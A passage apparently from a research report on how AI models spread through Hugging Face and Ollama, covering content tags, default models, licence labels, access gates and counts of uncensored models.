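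Chakraborti and colleagues looked at 7,092 models whose makers had released the training data. Model cards with an evaluation section had about 2.5 times the odds of also having a risk section. But among the 789 models that had also competed on Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard, a one-standard-deviation increase in accuracy was associated with 53% lower odds of a risk section. Makers competing for rank may put their effort into the score. However, only about 69 of the 789 models had a risk section, and a correlation can't show that the leaderboard caused the difference.

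In the same data, the models with adult-content tags apparently had no risk sections. The paper doesn't state this, but its estimate for that group is extremely negative and has a p-value of 0.97, a combination that typically occurs in this kind of regression when a group has no positive cases. The group may have included only a handful of models.

### The "not-for-all-audiences" tag

Uploaders can add the tag "not-for-all-audiences" to a card's header as a content warning, and other people can propose it. Hugging Face's *Ethics and Society Newsletter #3* (2023) explains that anyone can edit the card, submit the change and wait for the owner to accept it. Staff also use this route. In *add NFAA tag*, the employee giadap told one uploader that the tag "prevents other users from seeing un-requested sexualized content". Another employee, no-mad, cited the content guidelines in *Add NFAA tag*,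 as did Impulse2000, apparently an ordinary user, in *Add not-for-all-audiances tag to comply with HF guidelines*. Chakraborti and colleagues write that moderators also assign the tag, so staff may not always wait for the owner's consent.

One tagged language model's page on Hugging Face shows the tag at the top and hides the model card behind a notice until the visitor clicks "View model card". The instructions for downloading and running the model remain visible. Users can turn off these notices in their account settings.

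The tag also disadvantages the uploader by limiting how people can run the model. In a forum thread, *'Model is not for all audiences' error*, a user could not run an uncensored image model through the Inference API, which runs models on remote servers, even after changing that setting. A later reply explained that the service is unavailable for tagged models. People could still download the model and run it themselves.

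Hugging Face's documentation mentions the notice but doesn't mention any effect on search results. The newsletter describes lower visibility as a separate measure. When users flag a model as high risk, Hugging Face considers showing it less in the trending tab and in feeds, asking the owner to gate it or make it private, or disabling access. ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face may unrank Content* (2026), part of an archive of companies' terms, quotes the phrase "Unranking the Content" from the company's April 2025 content policy.

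The June 2026 list, visible to logged-out visitors, included a repository with a sexual title and a language model without its refusal training. The list doesn't show whether either had the tag. The tag alone probably doesn't change search results, and anyone could check this by logging out and searching for a tagged model.

### Candid labels help both sides

A candid label helps some people avoid a model and others find it. For *Unmoderated by Design*, a report from the research group AI Forensics, Bouchaud and Semenzin (2026) searched for Spaces tagged "NSFW" (not safe for work) and found tools for undressing people in photographs. The tag warns other visitors, but anyone who wants such a tool can run the same search. Research like this depends on uploaders labeling their work candidly, as do keyword counts of uncensored models and studies of Civitai's "Celebrity" tag.

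Users might still find these tools without the label. Bouchaud and Semenzin set up their own image-editing Spaces with no sexual branding, and most of the requests they received were still sexual. Many people seem to try whichever image editor they come across. Labels probably matter more for models that people have to download, because trying twenty of those could take an evening. Without labels, researchers and moderators would have to test models one by one or find another way to identify them.

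### When moderators rely on labels

Uploaders have less reason to label a model honestly if the label can get it removed. The best evidence that they respond this way comes from Civitai, which banned models of real people in May 2025. Users copied many of them to Hugging Face, where 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reported more than 5,000 that July.

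The copies had names like "LORA" or "Test model", so a moderator searching Hugging Face for a celebrity's name would not find them. The people behind the copying had built a separate website, outside Hugging Face's control, to index them. A visitor could enter a model's old name, its former Civitai address or its hash, a fingerprint computed from the file's contents, and get a link to the copy. 404 Media's reporter found the copies with the help of two researchers, Wagner and Cetinic, who had a list of the deleted models and their hashes.

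The case is good evidence that informative names can disappear after a ban, but weaker evidence that moderation by label was the cause. 404 Media found nothing in Hugging Face's policy that explicitly forbade models of real people, so the uploaders may have been guarding against a future ban. Some of them also used software that copies models in batches, which might have produced the bland names. No study seems to have compared tagging on a single hub before and after its moderators began to act on tags.

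Uploaders might stop using the "not-for-all-audiences" tag if it led to tougher treatment, though this is an inference from their incentives. An uploader who adds the tag already loses access to the Inference API, while one who omits it loses nothing unless somebody notices. Hiding tagged models from search would give uploaders another reason to omit the tag. Similarly, if Hugging Face removed every declared derivative of a banned model, an uploader could avoid removal by deleting the base_model line.

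Moderators can also use evidence that is harder for an uploader to fake. Hashes identify exact copies of a file under any name, but changing any part of the file changes its hash. *Filter out models tagged with nsfw*, an undated proposal by julien-c, another Hugging Face employee, suggests leaving tagged models out of a gallery and mentions a classifier that recognises explicit pictures. An August update to AI Forensics' *Unmoderated by Design* (2026) describes a prototype that tests whether a Space can produce sexual images of people without their consent. The group ran it on Hugging Face and found Spaces that could.

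Tests like this don't depend on the uploader's honesty, but they may flag tools that people made for other purposes. Bouchaud and Semenzin prompted the models behind nine leading image-editing Spaces to undress a person in an AI-generated picture, and seven did. A moderator who acted on that result alone would have to restrict most of the leading image editors on the site.

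## Default models and one-command installation

A programmer can run a model from Hugging Face without opening the website or knowing the model's name. Transformers, the company's software library, includes a function called `pipeline` that needs only the name of a task. Hugging Face's *Transformers, what can they do?*, a lesson for beginners, introduces it with a program that judges whether a sentence is positive or negative:

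```
from transformers import pipeline
classifier = pipeline("sentiment-analysis")
```

Nothing in this program says which model to use, so the library's developers have made that choice for the user.

### From a task to a model

When the program runs, `pipeline` first checks whether the task name is an alias. In Hugging Face's *Source code for transformers.pipelines*, "sentiment-analysis" is an alias for "text-classification". The function then looks up the task in the library's table of default models. The default for text classification is distilbert-base-uncased-finetuned-sst-2-english, an English model with 67 million weights. `pipeline` downloads the model, saves a copy for next time and prints a warning. In the log of a crashed Hugging Face Space, this warning includes the model's name and version (af0f99b) and the advice that leaving these unspecified "in production is not recommended".

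It is unclear how the developers chose the default models. A user asked in a forum thread, *Default models for pipeline tasks*, but nobody explained. A later reply reproduces the whole table of defaults from version 4 of the library. The default for text generation was GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, and the defaults for summarising text and captioning images came from individuals' accounts. Most of the models are small and several years old. The developers probably picked models that download quickly and seldom revisited their choices.

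The sentiment model has a known bias. According to its Hugging Face card, *DistilBERT base uncased finetuned SST-2*, the model gives "This film was filmed in France" a 0.89 probability of being positive, and 0.08 when Afghanistan replaces France. The card advises users to test for such bias before relying on the model, but a beginner can run the two lines above without seeing the card.

The same model name can load different files over time, because the model's owner can change them. Hugging Face keeps a history of each repository and gives every change an identifier. According to Hugging Face's *Pipelines*, users can pass one of these identifiers as the "revision" to pin the model to that version. If they don't specify a revision, they get "main", normally the newest version. A program that loads Heron without a revision may behave differently after the laboratory uploads new weights. Pinning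 prevents this and also helps if a stranger takes over an abandoned account name, but a pinned program doesn't receive corrections.

Someone who names no model gets a pinned version, because the table stores one with each default. In a snapshot of the repository history for Hugging Face's *distilbert-base-uncased-finetuned-sst-2-english*, the newest change was 714eb0f, while the version in the warning was af0f99b. The newest change seems to have corrected only the model card, so the difference was harmless here.

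### How much of the download count comes from the default

A copy of the sentiment model's Hugging Face page saved in February 2026 showed 4,166,998 downloads in the previous month. By May, the listing *distilbert-base-uncased-finetuned-sst-2-english*, by the software company Mixpeek, gave 3.4 million. Nothing suggests that the default changed in between, so something else must explain most of the 18% fall.

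Some of these downloads surely come from people who named only a task, as the beginners' lesson teaches. Others come from people who typed or copied the model's name. Hugging Face's *Pipeline*, a guide to the function, names this model in one of its examples, and the ready-made code on a Hugging Face model page always includes the model's name. One company's automatic tests could also account for a large share, because Hugging Face counts repeat requests.

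Hugging Face's *Transformers v5* (2025) reports more than 3 million installations of the library a day, or about 90 million a month. Even if each of the 4.17 million downloads came from a different installation that used the default, under 5% of installations would have loaded it. Many installations are automated, so this rough ceiling is a poor measure of the share of people who rely on the default.

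Hugging Face could probably tell from its logs how many downloads of a default model come from programs that rely on the default, because those programs request the pinned version, while programs that name the model without a revision request "main". The company doesn't seem to have published this figure.

A model can evidently reach the top ten without being the default. The August 2023 list included GPT-2, the default for text generation, but it also included the Brazilian student's speech recognition model, even though the default for that task in the version 4 table was a model made by Facebook.

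Version 5 of the library accidentally created a better test of how default status affects downloads. In *Pipeline tutorial, summarization doesn't work*, a learner ran the summarising example from Hugging Face's course and got an error, because the new version had dropped that task and its default model. A reply in *Issue with summarization and translation pipeline* explained that Hugging Face now recommends chat models for such work. Nobody seems to have compared downloads of the old default summariser with those of a similar model before and after the change. Both models lost the convenience of the `pipeline` function, but only the old default also lost its default status, so any extra fall in its downloads would be a fair estimate of how much being the default had added.

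### Short names in Ollama

In the Ollama command `ollama run heron`, `heron` is short for `library/heron:latest`. "Library" is the collection that Ollama's staff maintain. Anyone with an account can publish a model, but only under the account's name, as in `ollama run anna/heron`. The staff therefore decide which model gets the plain name `heron`, and they don't appear to have published their criteria.

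The staff attach the label "latest" to one of the versions on a model's page, which need not be the newest. Heron's page might offer three sizes, each at several levels of compression. A user who types only "heron" gets the version labeled "latest", usually a 4-bit copy. If the staff move the label, the same command gives new users a different version. Existing users keep their old copy until they ask for an update.

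The label can even determine whose base model a person runs. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model with 671 billion weights, along with several small models made by training other companies' models on R1's answers. Ollama listed them all under the name deepseek-r1. At first, anyone who typed `ollama run deepseek-r1` got a model with 7 billion weights derived from Alibaba's Qwen. This default was sensible in one respect, because the full R1 takes up about 400 gigabytes even when compressed and would not run on a normal computer. But a user who didn't read the page could easily mistake the small model for the one in the news.

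A model doesn't need to be in the library to reach Ollama's users. Applications that use uncensored models cite Ollama more often than Hugging Face, and Ollama can also fetch models directly from Hugging Face. cowley.tech's *Running Hugging Face models on Ollama* (2026) gives the example `ollama run hf.co/Menlo/Lucy-gguf:Q4_K_M`, in which the user specifies the site, account, repository and level of compression. An undated guide by Hugging Face counted 45,000 public models that Ollama could run this way. Ollama's staff therefore have considerable power over what people get when they type a short name, but much less over what people can run.

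| What the user types | What the user has chosen | What someone else has chosen |
|---|---|---|
| `pipeline("sentiment-analysis")` | The task | The model and a pinned version |
| `pipeline(model="heron-lab/heron-8b")` | The model | The current version |
| The same, with a revision | The model and version | Nothing about the weights |
| `ollama run heron` | A name | The size, compression and sometimes the base model |
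| `ollama run hf.co/anna/heron-gguf:Q4_K_M` | The account, model and compression | The current file |

### Buttons and file formats

Few people type a command as long as the last one in the table. Hugging Face users can click "Use this model", pick Ollama from a menu and copy the finished command. The menu offers a choice of compression levels, but the command in cowley.tech's example already has Q4_K_M filled in. "Q4" means roughly 4 bits per weight, "K" refers to a way of rounding weights in groups, and "M" (medium) means that some tables of weights get more bits than others. Most people probably accept the default, so mistakes in the menu matter. For one Russian-language model, the copied command specified a 4-bit version that Ollama failed to download, though the file was in the repository and the 2-bit and 8-bit versions worked.

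The button has little influence over which model people want, because they are already on the model's page when they click it, but it has more influence over whose copy they install. rollama's *Hugging Face Models*, a guide to using Ollama from the programming language R, explains that Ollama can use models from Hugging Face only if they are in GGUF, the single-file format. Heron's laboratory uploaded its weights in another format, so its page has no Ollama command to copy.

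This is why a quantised copy matters more to the nurse than the original. Even if the original fitted on her laptop, her program couldn't read it. She can use Heron only once a redistributor posts a GGUF copy. A model that nobody converts will hardly spread among people like her, however well it does in tests. Engineers with large graphics cards, though, can load the original through Transformers or vLLM.

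Compression is sometimes a default as well. According to Hugging Face's *Transformers.js* documentation, the web browser version of the library loads 8-bit weights by default, except when running on a graphics chip. LM Studio lets users choose the level of compression, but all the examples for it in Hugging Face's *Hub documentation* download from one account, lmstudio-community.

That account leads every developer in the figures from Longpre and colleagues. Its lead is probably the best available sign of what defaults can do, because LM Studio's users could have found the same models under many other accounts. It doesn't show that LM Studio made anyone want a particular model, since a user who searches the program for Qwen has already chosen Qwen.

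### Running a model on someone else's computer

People who don't want to install anything can send requests to a model through Hugging Face, which passes them to one of several companies it calls inference providers. If the user doesn't name a provider, Hugging Face's software selects one. Depending on the settings, it may choose by speed, price or the user's order of preference. The choice of provider affects who earns money from the request and who sees its contents. The user gets the requested model either way, though providers may compress it to different degrees.

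The providers have more influence through their choice of which models to run. Some models can't be tested in the browser this way, although the beginners' lesson says they all can. No provider runs shahd882's *my-sentiment-model*, a fine-tune of the default sentiment model, according to its page, where visitors can ask for support. It had 8 downloads in the previous month, though it would probably have had few anyway because its model card is empty. Providers also have good reason to use their computers for models people already use. Still, a visitor can try a popular model in seconds but has to install an obscure one to find out whether it is better.

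Companies that want to keep a model running permanently can rent a server for it with a few clicks. Microsoft's cloud service offers the default sentiment model this way, on a page titled *distilbert-distilbert-base-uncased-finetuned-sst-2-english*. Mixpeek's listing for the model includes the tag "deploy:azure", which suggests that Hugging Face uses tags to decide which models get a deployment button.

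### Safety settings as defaults

Some defaults protect the user. A repository can contain program code as well as weights, and running a stranger's code is dangerous. The `pipeline` function therefore ignores such code unless the user sets `trust_remote_code` to true, which Hugging Face advises only for people who trust the repository and have read the code. However, the card for a model that needs its own code usually includes a sample program that already sets the option to true, so the uploader has made that choice for anyone who copies the sample.

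Other defaults protect third parties. The original Stable Diffusion pipeline in Diffusers, Hugging Face's library for image generators, checks each picture before showing it. A second model converts the picture into a list of numbers, $v$, and the filter compares it with stored lists $c_1, \dots, c_{17}$ that represent sexual concepts. The filter blacks out the picture if, for any concept $i$,

$$\frac{v \cdot c_i}{\|v\|\,\|c_i\|} > t_i,$$

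where $t_i$ is a threshold for that concept. The left-hand side is close to 1 when the two lists point in nearly the same direction. None of this changes the image generator itself, so a person running the pipeline on their own computer can turn the filter off with one setting.

How much protection a default filter gives depends on who turns it off. Suppose 1,000 people each make 100 pictures. Fifty of them want sexual pictures and get one every time. The other 950 don't, but one in 200 of their pictures turns out sexual by accident. Without a filter, the group makes 5,000 + 475 = 5,475 sexual pictures. If a default filter catches 90% of sexual pictures but 45 of the 50 turn it off, those 45 still make 4,500. The five who keep the filter get 50 past it, and the 950 get about 48. The total is about 4,598, which is 16% lower, even though more than 95% of users kept the default.

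The filter works very well for the 950, removing nine in ten of the pictures they didn't want. It does far less to protect someone whose photograph another person wants to turn into a nude. The numbers are invented, but the pattern should hold for any filter that users can easily remove, because the people most likely to remove it are the ones it was meant to stop.

A filter on a hosted service is harder to avoid because visitors to a Space can't change the code that runs there. But the Space's owner can change it, and Bouchaud and Semenzin found output moderation in only about 3% of the Spaces they examined.

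### Whether skilled users ignore defaults

Defaults are arguably a hub's strongest influence on which models spread. Search results show alternatives, but someone who types a short name to install a model may never learn that there was a choice. In 2022, Google paid Apple about $20 billion under a deal that made it the default search engine in Apple's browser, even though users can change that setting in a few seconds. Google has excellent data on what people do with such settings, and it evidently expected most of them to keep the default.

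Defaults may influence people who download models less than people who use browsers, because people who download models are more skilled. Consistent with this, GPT-2 was the default text-generation model in version 4 while DeepSeek and Qwen became some of the most popular models on the site. Few engineers would probably accept GPT-2 for a product. In one of Hugging Face's own examples, it continues a sentence about baking with "the cake is going to fall out". The company's course also describes its one-line examples as "mostly for demonstrative purposes".

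The reply seems right about the choice of a model family, at least for people who build products. It is weaker for compression and packaging, because even an expert may not care which of five similar copies they get. Skilled users also make choices for other people. If an engineer at the hospital builds a note-taking program on Heron, the nurses who use it get Heron by default, and whether the model still refuses certain requests depends on which copy the engineer picked.

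Coding agents complicate the reply further, since they increasingly do the work of the skilled user. Hugging Face's *Quickstart* now suggests installing instructions for agents on using Transformers, so a person can ask for a trained model without writing the program. If the request doesn't name a model, the agent has to pick one, and it may well take the one in the nearest example. The guide's text-generation examples still load Llama 2, a model from 2023. An agent that copied them would be using an informal default, and `pipeline` would print no warning because the code names a model.

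## Licence labels and access gates

The hospital's header for its letter-writing model includes the line `license: apache-2.0`. Apache 2.0 is a software licence that lets anyone use, change and sell the work. The hospital can offer its version of Heron on those terms only if Heron's laboratory allowed it, and the hub does not seem to check.

### What the uploader declares

On Hugging Face, uploaders can pick a common licence from a menu, or choose "other" and give the name of their own licence with a link to its text. They can also choose "unknown". Stalnaker (2025), in *An Analysis of the Machine Learning Supply Chain on Hugging Face*, found that label on 4,419 models, about 1.5% of those with a licence label, and found no guidance on when to use it.

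The hub does check that the label is on its list. A forum thread, *Llama 3.1 licence not allowed in hub upload?*, describes an upload that failed because the list included the licences for Llama 2 and Llama 3 but not yet the one for Llama 3.1. The problem went away once the new name was added. The same upload would presumably have gone through with the false label "mit". Hugging Face could often catch such a mistake by comparing the model's licence with that of its base model, which the header also names, but its documentation doesn't describe any such comparison.

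### How the licences differ

Open-source licences don't restrict what people use the work for. Permissive licences, such as Apache 2.0 and MIT, mainly require anyone who passes the work on to keep the licence text and copyright notices. Copyleft licences, such as the GPL, also require modified versions to carry the same licence.

Responsible-AI licences (RAIL or OpenRAIL) let people modify and share a model but forbid certain uses, such as harassment. Makers of derivatives have to pass the restrictions on. The original Stable Diffusion had one of these licences. *Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses is Necessary*, a position paper in favour of such licences, counted 41,700 repositories that used them in January 2024, compared with 66,402 for Apache and 30,555 for MIT. MIT has since overtaken RAIL, according to *License Distribution on Hugging Face* (2026), a scan of about 2.9 million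 models by the analyst firm RedMonk.

Some companies write their own terms. Meta's *Llama 4 Community License Agreement* requires the names of derivatives to begin with "Llama" and copies to include a short notice. Users must also follow the *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy*, which forbids spam, fake reviews and impersonating people without their consent. The policy also denies people and companies based in the European Union the rights to Llama 4's multimodal models, which handle images as well as text. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives these restrictions as one reason to call Llama open-weight rather than open source.

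| Licence | Commercial use | Other forbidden uses | What a derivative must carry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apache 2.0, MIT | Allowed | None | Licence text and copyright notices |
| GPL | Allowed | None | The same licence |
| OpenRAIL | Usually allowed | A list of harmful uses | The same use restrictions |
| Llama | Allowed, but companies with over 700 million monthly users need Meta's permission | A list of harmful uses | The agreement, a notice and "Llama" in the name |
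| CC BY-NC | Forbidden | None | Credit to the maker |

Uploaders also alter standard licences. Some models from Kimi and Mistral have a "Modified MIT License", and RedMonk considers the changes large enough that the result is neither MIT nor open source. Most of these models are correctly filed under "other", so someone who filters for MIT won't see them.

### From a restricted base model to a permissive label

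Suppose Heron's laboratory forbids using the model to impersonate real people without their consent. Its terms also say that anyone who passes on Heron or a derivative must include a copy of them. The restriction could get lost like this:

1. The laboratory uploads Heron with the label "other" and a link to its terms.
2. The hospital uploads its fine-tuned version with the label "apache-2.0" and no copy of the terms. Perhaps the engineer picked the licence she knew best.
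3. A redistributor compresses the hospital's version and copies the label.
4. A software company filters for Apache 2.0, finds the compressed copy and builds a product that writes to patients in their own doctors' names. Nobody asks the doctors.

An Apache label on a Llama derivative doesn't protect a company that never saw the restriction in Llama's original licence. As RedMonk explains about such derivatives, "you may not convey rights you yourself do not have".

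The laboratory has the clearest grounds to object. It can demand that the hospital correct the label, or sue the hospital for breaking the terms. A contract claim against the company is harder because the company never agreed to the terms. The laboratory would probably have to argue that the hospital had no right to license the model, so the company infringed copyright by copying it.

Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026) support part of this argument in *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*. They note that courts have enforced open-source licence conditions through copyright, and they treat a model inside an application like any other software component. But a model's licence conditions can be enforced this way only if copyright covers its weights. Weights are numbers computed by a machine, and it is unsettled whether the law protects them as it protects code that a person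 wrote.

The company could complain to the hospital about the false label, but under the Apache licence the work comes without any warranty, including one that the licensor owns it. The doctors, whom the restriction was meant to protect, aren't party to the licence and would have to rely on some other law.

In practice, enforcement depends largely on whether the laboratory notices a licence problem and thinks it is worth pursuing. Laufer and colleagues suggest that pressure towards openness outweighs the fear of enforcement. In their data, when the licence on models derived from Google's Gemma changed, it most often became Apache 2.0 or MIT. The Gemma licence required people to pass on its terms and forbade uses such as generating pornography, and neither replacement has such rules.

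### How many models have no licence label

In July 2024, Stalnaker collected 760,460 models from Hugging Face and found that only 37.8% declared a licence in a form that software could read. Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025), in *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, collected 1,627,519 models up to April 2025 and could sort the licences of 605,367, or about 37%. RedMonk ran a scan in May 2026 and found that almost 70% of models had no licence.

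A missing label is legally worse than a restrictive one, because by default only the copyright holder may copy or change a work. Asking the owner may not help. In *Can you please add a License?*, a thread by xfalcox on one model's page, a user pointed out that the repository had no explicit licence. The request had gone unanswered for over a year when someone asked again.

Missing licence labels are a smaller problem when measured by downloads, because most unlabelled models have few users. Downloads haven't shifted from open licences to licences with acceptable-use policies. Among the popular models that Longpre and colleagues sampled, the share with acceptable-use policies fell from 14.5% in 2023 to 9.7% in 2025, while the share with no documented licence rose slightly to 31.2%. Many people therefore use models without knowing what they are allowed to do with them.

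### How many labels conflict

Stalnaker compared 274,104 pairs of parent and child models and found that the licence information differed in 66,460 of them, or 24%. In nearly a third of those, the parent had a licence and the child had none. Once a chain of derivatives had lost its licence information, a later model restored it only 15.9% of the time.

Most of the gap between Stalnaker's 24% and the 15% that Laufer and colleagues found probably comes from how the two studies treat missing labels. Without the children that had no licence, Stalnaker's figure would be 16 or 17%. Neither figure is a rate of violations, because a derivative of an MIT model can have an Apache licence and still comply if its maker keeps the original notice.

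However, the changes have a clear direction. Laufer and colleagues put the 20 most common licences in the order that best matched the changes from parent to child, and 84% of the changes followed it. Gemma came first, followed by several versions of Llama and OpenRAIL, while Apache and most copyleft licences were in the second half. If uploaders were simply picking the wrong item from a menu, the changes would be split more evenly between the two directions.

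Stalnaker also tested a rule that software can check easily. Derivatives of Llama 3 must have names that begin with "Llama 3", but only 473 of the 3,335 models with that licence (14.2%) had names beginning with "llama3". This figure probably understates compliance, because names on Hugging Face can't contain spaces and the search seems to have missed the many names written with "Llama-3". Nearly 73% of the names contained "llama".

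Some people follow a licence's formalities closely while ignoring its spirit. huihui-ai, an account that publishes uncensored models, uploaded a 314-byte file with the notices for Llama, Gemma and Qwen. Such notices are easy to include, and anyone can see whether they are there, but it is much harder to check whether people use the model for something the licence forbids.

*From Hugging Face to GitHub* examined the next step, from models to applications. The researchers took 9,112 models with more than 20 likes and searched GitHub for Python programs that load them. They found 362,424 links between a model and a project where they could compare the two licences. Under their rules, the licences conflicted in 128,568 of these links (35.5%).

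The rate depends heavily on those rules. With the European Commission's compatibility rules, which don't cover licences written for AI models, the rate was 3.2%. Jewitt and colleagues added a rule that an application must include the terms of any model it loads that has an AI-specific licence. Projects with a permissive licence that load such a model account for 109,214 of the conflicts. Without them, the rate would fall to 5.3%.

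I.e. the 35.5% is mostly a claim about programs like this one:

```
from transformers import pipeline
writer = pipeline(model="heron-lab/heron-8b")
```

A programmer who puts these two lines on GitHub under the MIT licence has not distributed Heron. The program downloads the model from the laboratory's page when someone runs it, and the MIT licence covers only the programmer's own code. She does not seem to have relicensed the model, though a company that ships the weights inside its product would be in a different position. The 35.5% figure is better evidence that programmers don't tell their users about a model's restrictions than that they are breaking the law.

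In their later audit, Jewitt and colleagues found that 95.8% of 4,077 models labelled with a permissive licence (MIT, Apache or BSD) came without the full licence text. Only 3.2% had both the text and a copyright notice, compared with 74.2% of the GitHub applications in the study. The researchers call this "permissive washing" and warn that people who rely on such labels may have no valid licence.

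That risk is probably small when the label comes from the model's own maker. A laboratory that labelled its work "mit" would struggle to persuade a court that it hadn't meant to give permission. The hospital's label is much riskier to rely on, because the hospital was giving away rights that belonged to someone else. Adding the full Apache licence text would make its repository look more complete but wouldn't fix this problem.

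### Whether the label affects what spreads

None of these studies measured whether a restrictive label reduces a model's downloads. The drift towards permissive labels suggests uploaders think it does, though some may just prefer a licence they know. A better test would be to track the downloads of a model whose maker changes the licence but not the weights.

Licence labels probably matter most to companies with lawyers. An engineer choosing a model for a product may filter out everything without an Apache or MIT licence before looking at any test results. A nurse running a model on her own laptop is unlikely to look at its licence. Licence labels may therefore affect which models end up in products but have hardly any effect on what individuals run at home, including people who want to do something the licence forbids.

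### How a gate works

A gate makes people respond to the terms before they get the files. Hugging Face's *Gated models* explains that a model is gated only if its owner turns on access requests. Visitors to a gated model must log in, open its page in a browser and agree to share their username and email address with the owner. Programs can download the files only with an access token from an approved user's account.

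Under automatic approval, the default for gated models on Hugging Face, visitors get access as soon as they request it. Under manual approval, the owner accepts or rejects each request. The owner can also add fields to the request form, such as company, country and intended use, or a checkbox promising not to use the model commercially. Hugging Face doesn't describe any check on whether the answers are true.

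The owner sees lists of pending, accepted and rejected users, and can download a file with each person's username, full name, email address and time of request. Organisations on a paid plan can put a group of models behind a single gate, and Hugging Face provides the same lists and reports for the group. Owners can also handle requests outside the site. When Meta first released Llama 2, people had to apply on Meta's website.

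A gate can also block users in the European Union, whom the site identifies by IP address. This would suit a licence like Llama 4's, although users could get around the block by connecting through a server outside the EU. Hugging Face's sample header for the feature lists the model's licence as MIT, which has no territorial limits. Anyone who downloads such a model through the gate is free to post it elsewhere for EU users to download.

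Hubs can use gates as a compromise between leaving a model alone and removing it, as Hugging Face first proposed for GPT-4chan.

### What revoking access can undo

An owner can withdraw a user's access at any time without notice. Suppose the laboratory had gated Heron, and the hospital's engineer had clicked "agree" before downloading it. When the laboratory discovered the false Apache label, it would reject her account, and she couldn't apply again.

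She can no longer download Heron, and any machine that fetches a fresh copy with her token will fail the next time it starts. But her saved copy still works, as do the hospital's version, the redistributor's copy and the company's product. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), a proposal for limiting access to the most capable models, points out that a developer who hosts a model can monitor its use, update its safeguards or shut it down, but can do none of this to a copy that someone has downloaded.

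Revoking access can even make things slightly worse. If the laboratory later fixes a fault in Heron, the engineer can't download the corrected weights from the model's page, and she may keep using the faulty ones.

The gate strengthens the laboratory's legal position against the engineer because it records who agreed to the terms and when. The laboratory has no such record for the company, which downloaded a copy from a page without a gate.

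### Downloads and ungated copies

Nobody seems to have measured how much a gate reduces downloads. Longpre and colleagues report that gated models accounted for about 3.6% of downloads in 2025: 2.4% for models that only required users to accept conditions, and 1.2% for those that also required them to share information. These figures don't show how many more downloads the same models would have had without a gate. Meta and Google gate some very popular models, which would have a large share of downloads under almost any rules.

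Even comparing one model's download count before and after gating could mislead. Suppose 1,000 people a month want Heron and the laboratory adds a gate. 700 fill in the form, 200 download an ungated copy from someone else, and 100 give up. Downloads from the laboratory's page fall by 30%, but the number of people who get Heron falls by only 10%. The count would also fall if automated tests stopped working because they lacked an access token, even if nobody had lost interest in the model.

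Ungated copies of gated models are easy to find. In a forum thread, *Gated Repo Permission Still Pending*, a user was waiting for access to several Llama 3.1 and 3.2 models. Someone suggested using an ungated copy instead, such as those uploaded by unsloth, a company that makes software for fine-tuning. Such copies can be legal, because Meta's licence allows people to redistribute the models without a gate if they include the agreement and the notice.

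Many people probably bypass gates without knowing they exist. Among models created between August 2024 and August 2025, one of the ten most downloaded was a compressed copy of Meta's small Llama 3.2 model, with 1.0% of downloads, while Meta's original was not in the top ten. The copy was in a format for MLC, software that can run models inside a web browser. Visitors to a web page are unlikely to have a Hugging Face token, so the copy was presumably ungated. Most of its users probably used it because they needed a format that Meta's page didn't offer, not to avoid Meta's form.

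How well a gate works therefore depends partly on redistributors. If a hub applied the original model's gate to every declared quantised copy, people would have fewer easy ways around it. Uploaders could still avoid the gate by leaving out the base_model line, and programs that download copies automatically would stop working for anyone without an account.

### The case for and against gates

The best argument for a gate is that a small extra step may be enough to deter people who are only curious. Even an automatic gate shows users the terms, which a licence label at the top of a page may not do. It also gives the owner a list of people to check first if someone later misuses the model.

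That list is more useful when it is short. An owner who manually approved 40 researchers could contact all of them in an afternoon. If 400,000 people have clicked the button, the list hardly narrows the search for the person responsible, who may have used a throwaway account or never gone through the gate. Hugging Face writes that owners often use gates to share early research models before a wider release. Gates probably work best for this purpose, because few copies exist and the owner knows most of the people who have one.

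Manual approval also makes access unequal. In *Unable to access Llama 3.3 despite attaining it through Llama.com*, a user was refused on Hugging Face after being accepted on Meta's own site. Another user replied that Meta's employees decide these requests and that Hugging Face doesn't normally intervene. In *Request for reconsideration of gated model access*, hallowheart asked Meta to reconsider its refusal of access to SAM 3, a model that picks out objects in images. The applicant gave an affiliation with the Harbin Institute of Technology in China and described non-commercial research on robots. The post gives no reason for the refusal. The United States has restricted exports to that university since 2020, which may be the reason, though Meta could have had another.

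Access gates also hinder people who study or audit models. Stalnaker couldn't get the model cards of 7,258 models through Hugging Face's API, almost always because users had to accept terms first. These were under 1% of the models on the site, but they included models from Google and Meta and derivatives of them. A tool that traces the origins of a hospital's software could therefore fail on models that many others are built on.

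Automatic approval avoids most of the unfairness but leaves little control over who gets access. It does little to stop someone determined to misuse a model, who can make up the answers and start downloading within a minute. A gate with real checks would be more of an obstacle, but only until someone who passed them posted a copy.

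## How uncensored language models spread

*Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), by the AI security company 10a Labs, gives the most detailed count of uncensored models, meaning models whose refusal training someone has removed. The company searched Hugging Face for 55 terms associated with such models, some in Chinese or Japanese, and collected everything from 15 accounts it already knew to be prolific. It then used GPT-5, an OpenAI language model, to sort the resulting 17,727 repositories and reject false hits, which made up 30% of them.

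That left 12,360 repositories published between January 2024 and early March 2026: 3,471 original uncensored models, 8,164 compressed copies, 547 merges and 178 datasets. The 12,182 models, counting copies and merges, equal about 0.4% of the nearly three million models on Hugging Face in June 2026. Their share of language models must be higher, because the three million also include image generators, speech recognisers and other kinds of model.

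### How many copies each original has

Dividing 8,164 copies by 3,471 originals gives an average of 2.4 copies each. The copies are spread very unevenly, though. huihui-ai, the account with the careful licence notices, published 192 of the originals, and other accounts made about 1,800 copies of them. The averages for huihui-ai and for everyone else are therefore

$$\frac{1800}{192} \approx 9.4 \quad \text{and} \quad \frac{8164 - 1800}{3471 - 192} \approx 1.9.$$

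One account has under 6% of the originals but is the source of 22% of the copies. Many other originals may have no copies.

The ratio counts repositories, so a repository with an uncensored Heron at five levels of compression would count as one copy. The ratio also does not measure use, because 10a Labs did not report downloads.

Three accounts made 52% of the copies of uncensored models, and one of them, mradermacher, made 36%. mradermacher takes requests from the public and has had about 3,000 discussions about them, so its copies partly reflect what people already wanted. Only 24% of the makers of original models also redistribute models. 10a Labs concludes that removing an original does little to reduce the supply.

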